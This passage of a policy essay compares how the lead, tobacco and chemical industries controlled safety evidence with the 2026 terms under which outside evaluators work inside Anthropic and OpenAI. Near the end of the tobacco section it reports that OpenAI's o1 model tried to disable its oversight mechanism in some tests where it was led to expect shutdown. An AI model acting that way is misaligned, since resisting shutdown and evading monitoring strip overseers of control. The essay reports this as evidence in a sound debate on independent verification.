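Outsiders who asked other questions could face pressure from the industry. In 1943 Randolph Byers described behavioural problems in 20 children who had been poisoned by lead. Kovarik recounts that lead-industry officials offered to fund Byers's research and threatened a lawsuit when he refused. His research did not continue.

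Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring traces of lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating the samples. Once he learned to exclude it, he could measure natural levels of lead far more accurately than the lead specialists, whose figures mistakenly included industrial lead.

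In a 1965 article, Patterson estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and he attacked Kehoe's threshold as unsupported by evidence. Kehoe, who reviewed the article for the journal, thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that others could demolish the argument. Both testified at Senate hearings in June 1966. Kehoe maintained that years of research had settled the matter. Patterson told the senators that public health agencies should not work with an industry to decide whether its product was dangerous.

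Patterson lost research funding over this, and trustees of his institute who worked for oil companies pressed for his dismissal. Other funders supported him, and later work on polar ice and ocean sediments confirmed that most modern lead pollution was man-made. Patterson needed both skills from another field and money that the lead industry did not control to challenge Kehoe's data.

In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the milk teeth of about 2,500 schoolchildren and found that children with more lead did worse in school, even after adjusting for social class and other factors. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data. Lawyers for Ethyl later prompted a federal misconduct inquiry. Both challenges failed, but Needleman spent years defending the work.

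### How the lead came out

In December 1970, Congress passed a Clean Air Act that required car emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel, but not lead, to be cut by 90%. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, proposed to meet the targets with a catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gases as they pass over platinum. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it, so any car with a converter needed unleaded fuel, regardless of what its maker believed about lead's effects on health.

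What would happen to the fuel for older cars depended on the health evidence rather than the converter. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had asked the National Research Council to review that evidence, and the council's 1972 report found no clear proof that lead in ordinary city air was harming the general population. Critics complained that some of the report's authors had ties to the lead and fuel industries, and that the council had left Patterson off the panel.

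The report was also a poor fit for the EPA's legal task. It focused mainly on known harm, much as Kehoe would have, while the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to act against a fuel additive that would endanger public health. The EPA therefore did not base its rules on the report, and its staff wrote their own assessment. They argued that lead from exhaust added to what people already got from food, water and paint, and that children also swallowed it in dust.

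In 1973, when the average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead, the EPA ordered refiners to cut their average to 1.7 grams from January 1975 and to 0.5 grams by 1979. Ethyl sued, and a panel of federal appeals judges set the rules aside as "arbitrary and capricious". In March 1976 the full court reversed that decision, holding that the law was precautionary and that the EPA did not have to prove actual harm before acting. The ruling ended the Kehoe rule for petrol in the United States, 51 years after the Washington conference.

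New cars with converters appeared from 1975, and filling stations across the country installed unleaded pumps. Because older cars stayed on the road for years, 40% of the petrol sold in 1985 was still leaded. By then the EPA was limiting the lead in each gallon of leaded petrol rather than the average across all petrol. It lowered that limit from 1.1 grams to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. According to Kovarik, the lead content of American petrol fell by more than 98% between 1970 and 1986. By the time Congress's ban on the remaining leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, children's average blood lead had fallen by more than three quarters.

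Independent research was only part of the reason for the phase-out. Patterson published in 1965, but the EPA did not order any reduction until eight years later. In that time, Congress passed a law that did not require proof of harm, and the largest carmaker, which no longer owned any of Ethyl, found a commercial reason to want unleaded fuel.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

Frontier AI companies also decide which outsiders may see the evidence about their models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. Their agreements with the evaluators settle many of the same points as General Motors' contract with the Bureau of Mines.

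Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto the six-member team's conclusions. Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

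METR had already been working at Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment for this, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR can afford to refuse fees, since it reported in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. Kehoe, by contrast, depended on the lead industry for almost everything.

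METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. General Motors could have kept such a finding out of the Bureau of Mines study.

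OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the terms. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar behaviour in its models.

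| | General Motors and the Bureau of Mines | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | General Motors | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing and equipment |
| Who may redact or delay | General Motors controlled the results and the release date | Anthropic may redact | OpenAI may request redactions and delays |
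| Who may veto | General Motors | Nobody | OpenAI has no veto over findings on released models, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI also approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. In return, Transluce may publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

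Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the project's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request the removal of evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

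Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

These terms are much better than those of 1924. Neither METR nor Transluce depends on a fee from the company it examines, and both can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. The right to disclose this also discourages a company from removing a bad result, because readers would learn that it had removed something important.

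The companies still control what the evaluators can see. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the November terms fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Access to employees matters because they can tell an evaluator which questions to ask. The Bureau of Mines study failed partly because it never tested what happens when lead dust accumulates.

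The companies can also end these arrangements. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the October terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's willingness to disagree in public is some evidence of its independence, but the criticism about its authority still applies. The 1926 committee could ask for its investigation to continue but could not require it. Similarly, Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details.

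The hardest problem is evidence that nobody else can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated, with high uncertainty, that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know far more about the gaps than readers of the Bureau of Mines study did, but they still have to trust METR's judgment.

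Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment, particularly since researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Kehoe's threshold lasted for decades partly because few people outside the laboratory could test it. METR has no product to defend, so its errors are less likely to favour the company, but other researchers need the underlying evidence to find those errors.

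Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The motive may partly be safety, because Anthropic has called for the whole industry to slow down, but withholding the information also protects the company from competitors. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence but does not prevent the company from showing it privately to Parliament.

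## Tobacco and the public denial of known harm

Unlike Ethyl, cigarette makers couldn't rely on a shortage of outside research. By the end of 1954, independent scientists had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Even so, American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966, and the wording Congress chose was mild.

### The evidence by 1954

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the increase, and researchers suspected that polluted air or cigarettes caused the rest. Doll and Hill set out to test both ideas in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Both were smokers, and according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome* (2005), they had expected tarred roads and car exhaust to be the more likely cause.

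Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked as much as one cigarette a day for a year, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer.

The gap looks small because nearly every man smoked, but smokers outnumbered non-smokers by about 324 to 1 in the first group and 23 to 1 in the second. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 14. For a rare disease, this is roughly how many times more likely smokers are than non-smokers to get it. Thun points out that researchers did not yet have this method in 1950, so doctors who read the paper did not see this figure.

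Patients with lung cancer might have exaggerated their past smoking, or interviewers who knew the diagnosis might have encouraged them to. Doll and Hill therefore looked at patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer, and found that their smoking histories resembled those of the other patients without it. The risk of lung cancer also rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. But Doll and Hill reported that patients who inhaled seemed to be in no more danger than those who did not, which did not fit their other findings.

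Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published a similar study four months earlier. As Doll and Hill summarise it, 51.2% of 605 men with lung cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for 20 years, compared with an estimated 19.1% of other male hospital patients. Three smaller studies that year also found a link. Many doctors still resisted the conclusion, partly because the method was unfamiliar and partly, Thun writes, because most of them smoked.

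To deal with the problem of memory, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society asked men about their smoking first and then tracked who died. Mendes writes in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement* that 22,000 volunteers enrolled about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69, starting in January 1952. Within 20 months, 4,854 of the men had died, according to *Cause of Lung Cancer*, a June 1955 newspaper report. Bommasani and colleagues report that the death rate was 52% higher among smokers than nonsmokers.

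In August 1954 Hammond and Horn wrote that they believed smoking caused the extra deaths from lung cancer and coronary disease. Over 44 months of follow-up, lung cancer killed 127 of every 100,000 cigarette smokers a year, compared with 13 of every 100,000 men who had never smoked.

### How the companies answered

In December 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that painting mice with tar from cigarette smoke gave many of them tumours. Disinformation Chronicle's *Transparency and Financial Conflicts of Interest in Science and Medicine* describes a meeting that month at New York's Plaza Hotel between the heads of the leading American tobacco companies and John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill persuaded them to fund science instead of shunning it, and to amplify the scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, according to *Activity of the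 Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

On 4 January 1954, most of the large tobacco companies published a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes, that authorities disagreed about them, and that nobody had proved smoking was one. They said they believed their products were not harmful. They also accepted their customers' health as a responsibility above every other business consideration, and promised to fund research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

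That March, George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said the company would stop business the next day if it had any knowledge that its product harmed customers. Like Kehoe's offer for leaded petrol, his promise left the company to judge the evidence itself.

A careful scientist could still have called the case against smoking unproven in January 1954. That became much harder in June, when Hammond and Horn presented their first results and Doll and Hill published early findings from a similar study of British doctors. The companies kept to their position. In June 1955, when Hammond and Horn reported that 8,105 of the men in their study had died, the research committee's chairman, Timothy Hartnett, replied that the study did not establish any cause and effect.

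The committee appointed Clarence Cook Little as its scientific director. He was a geneticist who had once run the American Cancer Society's forerunner and thought heredity was central to cancer. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the committee hired his deputy, Robert Hockett, from the sugar industry's research foundation. Much of the grant money went to university scientists studying how cancers begin, or possible causes such as heredity and viruses, and little of it went to testing whether cigarettes caused cancer.

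Much of this research was competent, but it helped the companies because they could cite every other possible cause as a reason to say the question was still open. They also never specified what result would settle the question, so they could call for more study indefinitely.

The best rival theory came from R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics and a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. Fisher suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and give them cancer, and he emphasized Doll and Hill's odd result about inhaling. Observational studies cannot directly rule out such a gene.

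In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder, worked out how common a gene would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smoking is harmless, the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*, and a share *p* of smokers and a share *q* of non-smokers carry it, then smokers have (1 + *p*(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*r* − 1)) times the risk of non-smokers. This ratio can't exceed *p*/*q*, however dangerous the gene is. To explain a ninefold difference in risk, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would need to. It would also have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones and less common in people who had quit, and nobody had found such a gene.

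Scientists with industry ties continued to publish results that suited the industry. *Tobacco in Australia* cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in one toxicology journal, which found that 76% of those with industry-affiliated authors reached self-serving conclusions and none reached unfavourable ones. These researchers could have produced that pattern just by choosing which questions to study and which results to submit.

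### What the companies knew

Internal documents show how far the companies' private views differed from their public ones.

| Subject | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm a link with heavy, prolonged smoking | In January 1954 R. J. Reynolds and other companies told newspaper readers that there was no proof |
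| Expert opinion | In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured North American laboratories and found that nearly everyone they met thought smoking caused lung cancer | For years afterwards the companies called the question an open controversy |
| Nicotine | In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote that the company was selling an addictive drug | In April 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive |

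The companies knew only a little more than outsiders about cancer, since Teague was reviewing studies that anybody could read, but they knew far more about nicotine. The Surgeon General's advisers still classed smoking as a habit in 1964, and the Surgeon General did not declare it addictive until 1988.

The most famous document is a 1969 memo in which a Brown & Williamson executive wrote "Doubt is our product" and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public had already absorbed. One memo written fifteen years after the Frank Statement is weak evidence of what the companies intended in 1954. Researchers also picked it out of millions of pages made public through lawsuits and the companies' 1998 settlement with the American states.

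The court findings are stronger evidence, because the companies had the chance to contest them. After a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had falsely denied the health effects of smoking from at least 1953 until at least 2000. She also found that they had formed an illegal "enterprise" that was likely to continue, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

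### The first warning label

American officials accepted the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer well before they acted on it. Surgeon General Leroy Burney made two statements that imposed no requirements. According to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*, he called excessive smoking one of the causes of lung cancer in 1957, and in 1959 he called it a principal factor in the disease's rise.

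Health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission in June 1961. Burney's successor, Luther Terry, chose ten experts after letting the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, strike out any candidate it objected to. This made it hard for the companies to call the committee biased later. The Public Health Service (1964) issued the committee's report ten years and a week after the Frank Statement. The report drew mainly on seven studies that had together followed 1,123,000 men. The experts concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, although the report's opening pages still referred to "the tobacco-health controversy".

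The Federal Trade Commission responded within months by ordering companies to warn, on packets and in advertisements, that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Before the order took effect, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a single line on each packet from January 1966: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The act barred states, cities and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packets or, until mid-1969, any health statement in advertisements. When a national law overrides state or local rules, lawyers call it pre-emption, which is now also at issue for state AI laws.

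The new label requirement suited the companies. The new wording mentioned neither cancer nor death. A single national label meant that companies didn't have to print a different one for each state. Bommasani and colleagues cite a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Advertisements, which reached people before they started smoking, needed no warning. In court, a company could argue that a smoker who fell ill had read the label and accepted the risk.

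British tobacco companies similarly promoted voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing to keep out binding rules and gain credibility with governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company, which showed that the industry knew the agreements did not work.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a stronger American warning would have changed smoking habits more. That is plausible but hard to establish, because the Federal Trade Commission's legal power to issue its order was disputed and the states might never have passed tougher laws. Publicity had some effect without a label. Americans' cigarette consumption peaked at 4,345 per person in 1963, the year before the Surgeon General's report.

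The industry's campaign was only one cause of delay. In a 1962 report, the subject of *Medicine and the Public*, the Royal College of Physicians told the British public plainly that smoking caused lung cancer, but cigarette packets in Britain carried no warning until 1971. Governments earned a great deal from tobacco taxes, and many ministers and doctors smoked.

Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a "sand in the gears" strategy of political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris designed to obstruct the EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke. The strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

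### Would transparency have been enough?

Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that transparency is necessary, but that someone independent must also verify what companies say. The case for transparency is clearer for nicotine than for cancer. If Brown & Williamson had published what it knew about addiction in 1963, the public might have learned of it decades earlier. Publishing Teague's survey would have added almost nothing to the science of lung cancer, although the companies could hardly have kept saying there was no proof.

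Hammond and Horn, the Royal College and the Surgeon General's committee all independently checked the industry's position on smoking and found it wrong. But none of them could order a warning, and when the Federal Trade Commission tried to, Congress overruled it. The tobacco case therefore suggests that some authority must also have the power and the duty to act on verified evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from oil companies. A report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned in 1968 linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's own researchers later projected global warming quite accurately, but the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The oil case is closer to frontier AI than the tobacco case is, because the harm the oil companies forecast had mostly not happened yet, and outsiders could not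 check the forecasts by counting deaths.

Bommasani and colleagues add that they are not suggesting AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some commenters on their draft went further, arguing that AI companies are more cooperative because they publish safety reports and frameworks and invite outsiders to attack their models. Several AI executives have also warned the public about their own technology.

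Promises alone are poor evidence that AI companies differ from the tobacco companies, which promised in 1954 to put health first and pay for research. Publishing unwelcome results is better evidence. In 2024, for example, OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable its oversight mechanism in 5% of tests in which it was led to believe that it would be shut down and that its actions were monitored. No cigarette company published comparable results about its own brands in the 1950s.

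In another respect, AI is harder to check than cigarettes were. Hammond and Horn did not need permission from tobacco companies to question 188,000 men, and any laboratory could buy a packet of cigarettes and test the smoke. Evaluators of unreleased AI models depend on the developer for access and may have to accept redactions. Independent verification could reveal more about frontier AI than it did about smoking, but AI companies have far more power to prevent it than tobacco companies had.

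## Chemicals sold before they were tested

By the 1970s American companies were selling tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, most of which had no published set of basic safety tests. Scientists knew to study cigarettes, but few had reason to study any particular solvent or coating among so many. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the EPA power to regulate these chemicals but left the agency to find most of the evidence.

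### Notice without tests

About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the Toxic Substances Control Act let all of them stay. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before starting production. It had to hand over any test results it already had, but it did not have to run new tests. If the EPA took no action in those 90 days, production could begin.

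*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review published nearly thirty years later by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. Most contained no test data at all. Some tests took over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a company could not be sure of earning back. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts a similar outcome when firms must disclose test results but do not have to test.

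The EPA filled the gap with computer models, which estimate a new chemical's toxicity from tested chemicals with a similar structure. In a 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the models predicted the toxicity of a set of polymers to rainbow trout very well, but they were wrong about the polymers' effect on algae growth in about a quarter of cases. Better data would have improved the models, but companies generally didn't have to submit tests showing that an existing chemical was harmless.

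The reviews still led to action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005. Companies withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes because the EPA had told them it planned restrictions. The agency imposed controls on more than 1,200 other chemicals, and for about 570 it required another notice before any significant new use.

The EPA had much more trouble with chemicals already on sale. Before it could order tests, it had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate. The agency therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could demand more, and it had to issue a formal rule each time. By 2005 it had ordered tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000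 chemicals.

In 1998, the EPA reviewed 2,863 chemicals that companies produced or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It found public data on all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour for about 7% of them, and none for 43%. Companies then volunteered to supply basic data on most of these chemicals, but no company volunteered for about 300 of them.

Outsiders could not easily do the work instead. GAO reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. The EPA could share that information with other federal agencies, but generally not with state regulators or foreign governments. It also lacked the staff to challenge many of the confidentiality claims.

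### Asbestos and the cost of proof

Asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products that contained it. Two years later, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the 1976 Act obliged the EPA to choose the least burdensome requirement that gave adequate protection, and the court held that the agency had not done so (Gelman 2025, *Asbestos Ban Under Fire*). The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, but had not properly costed the milder measures in between. The court also thought some of the benefits were too small. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and coatings would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives over 13 years.

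That was a fair criticism of the case for banning those three products. But as a general rule, it required the EPA to work through every milder option before it could ban anything. By 2005, the EPA had used this power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, and none after 1990, according to GAO.

In 2016, Congress rewrote much of the Act, removing the least-burdensome requirement and allowing the EPA to order testing without first writing a rule. The EPA must now also review chemicals in use and restrict those that pose too great a risk (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule*, 2025). It has issued test orders for nine of the next 20 chemicals it is evaluating (EPA, *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks*).

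New chemicals now need a formal decision from the EPA before anyone can make them. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) notes that the agency typically met its 90-day limit less than 10% of the time. Companies have a strong interest in faster reviews because a slow review now keeps a chemical off the market, whereas under the old Act it let the chemical on. At a hearing in March 2026 on a draft bill to amend the Act, the chairman of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) said its goal was to improve the review of new chemicals.

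Courts have still rejected EPA rules since the reform. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the agency's 2024 rule on the solvent methylene chloride, along with the finding of risk behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the risk assessment unsupported by substantial evidence, a stricter standard than most federal agencies have to meet. An agency can also fail that standard by regulating too little. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* describes a Ninth Circuit decision that sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated.

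In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the last type of asbestos in American commerce. Industry groups sued because they thought the rule went too far, while a union and several health organisations sued because they thought it did not go far enough. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (2026), one of the challengers, the government's lawyer argued at the hearing that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, it was hard to see what it could ban.

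On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the asbestos ban. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had shown standing, a sufficient stake in the outcome to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the ban the first on asbestos under the Act to survive an appeal. The judges did not consider the merits, so they did not say how much evidence a ban requires.

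The EPA may also get less money and look at fewer risks. The agency has proposed leaving some uses and exposures out of its risk evaluations (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026). Company fees pay for about a quarter of its new-chemicals programme (Bergeson & Campbell, *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act*, 2026), and its power to charge them runs out on 11 December (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Aidala thinks Congress may still renew the fees this session but probably won't make larger changes to the Act (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

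### No data, no market

Other governments demanded less proof of harm before acting. Howard (2011), reviewing the history *The Polluters*, contrasts Kehoe's demand for proof of an "actual hazard" with the physicist Lord Kelvin's approach. After arsenic in beer poisoned drinkers in Manchester in 1900, Kelvin led a Royal Commission that refused to call any amount acceptable without better data. Britain set strict limits, and other European countries followed. American fruit growers said the limits would bankrupt them, so the US Agriculture Department quietly tested fruit for export but not the fruit Americans ate.

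The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, is closer to Kelvin's approach. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. It may not sell the substance without registering it. Companies also had to register chemicals already on the market, by deadlines that ran from 2010 for the largest quantities to 2018 for the smallest.

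The required data depend on the tonnage, and each band adds to the ones below it.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main health and environmental data added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, poisoning from a single dose, mutations in bacteria, harm to algae and water fleas, breakdown in the environment |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study, a first screen for effects on reproduction, harm to fish, and a written safety assessment |
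| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn animals, long-term harm to aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Effects on unborn animals of a second species, and a longer study of reproduction |

Companies can sometimes replace a test with data from a similar chemical or an argument that the test is unnecessary. Many older substances in the lowest band need the full health data only if there is some sign of a hazard. For the larger animal studies, the company proposes a test and the agency decides whether to allow it.

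Tonnage is a crude guide to danger, since a gram of one substance can do more harm than a tonne of another. But a regulator can know the tonnage before it knows anything else, so it can ask for evidence of risk without already having any. Laws on frontier AI use computing power in a similar way. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. REACH attaches a list of tests to each tonnage band, but SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests.

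The agency does not approve a chemical by registering it. It checks that each file is complete but examines the science in only a sample. The quality of the files has been poor. In 2018 the agency looked closely at 286 files and found that about three quarters lacked important safety information. That figure overstates the problem, because the agency tends to pick files it already suspects. A German government study reported the same year found that roughly a third of the files on substances in the highest band fell short of the data requirements.

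Companies with deficient files usually kept selling while the agency asked for more information, which could take years. In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum share of files that the agency must check from 5% to 20%. Still, REACH has produced files on more than 20,000 substances. To obtain many of those files under the 1976 Act, the EPA would have had to write a rule for each substance.

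### What 3M and DuPont knew about PFAS

3M made PFOA and PFOS, two of the most widespread PFAS. From 1951, DuPont bought PFOA from 3M to make Teflon at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. Both chemicals were on sale long before the Toxic Substances Control Act passed in 1976, so the Act let them stay on the market untested.

By 1961, DuPont's toxicologists had found that PFOA enlarged rats' livers, and they advised handling it with extreme care. In 1975, two university scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, told 3M they had found an unfamiliar fluorine compound in blood bank samples and asked whether it might come from 3M's products. The company's chemists matched the compound to PFOS, but 3M did not tell the two scientists. In 1978, 3M gave PFOS to monkeys, and those on the higher doses died.

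In 1981, 3M warned DuPont that PFOA appeared to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont looked at seven babies born to women who worked with Teflon, and two had eye defects. Seven births are far too few to show that PFOA was responsible, but the defects were a good reason to do a proper study. DuPont moved women out of the work and did not publish its findings.

DuPont also found PFOA in the tap water of nearby towns in 1984. In 1991 its scientists set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water, and the company found more than that in a local supply. DuPont considered switching to another compound in 1993 but decided against it. Products made with PFOA were earning about $1 billion a year.

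The EPA could not easily have discovered any of this. It could order tests only if it had grounds to think that PFOA might be dangerous or that many people were exposed, and the best evidence for both was in company files. The Act required companies to report substantial risks, but the EPA relied on them to comply. There was also no federal limit on PFOA in drinking water, so the local water suppliers had no reason to look for it.

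3M told the EPA in 1998 that PFOS was present in the blood of the general population, and in 2000 it announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA. DuPont's records became public because of Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose family had sold the company land near Parkersburg. DuPont used the land for a landfill, and the family's cattle, which drank from the creek below it, began to waste away and die. A team of vets, half chosen by DuPont and half by the EPA, blamed the family for poor care of the herd.

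Tennant called Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer whose firm usually defended chemical companies. Bilott sued DuPont in 1999. While preparing the case, he found a letter from DuPont to the EPA that mentioned a substance he had never heard of, PFOA. He asked for everything DuPont had on it. The company refused, and in 2000 a judge ordered it to hand over the documents, which filled more than 110,000 pages. They showed that DuPont had put about 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA into the landfill above the Tennants' creek.

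In March 2001 Bilott sent regulators a summary almost a thousand pages long. A later lawsuit on behalf of people who drank the water ended in a settlement that paid for the missing research. About 69,000 residents gave blood samples and medical histories, and three epidemiologists accepted by both sides studied the results. In 2011 and 2012, sixty years after DuPont began using PFOA, they reported probable links between the chemical and six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease.

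The EPA set its first enforceable limits for PFAS in drinking water in April 2024. It limited PFOA and PFOS to four parts per trillion each, 250 times lower than DuPont's internal limit of 1991. It also set limits for three other PFAS and for certain mixtures, but American water suppliers do not have to meet any of these limits yet. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the PFOA and PFOS limits but extend the deadline for meeting them by two years, to 2031, and that it planned to withdraw the others.

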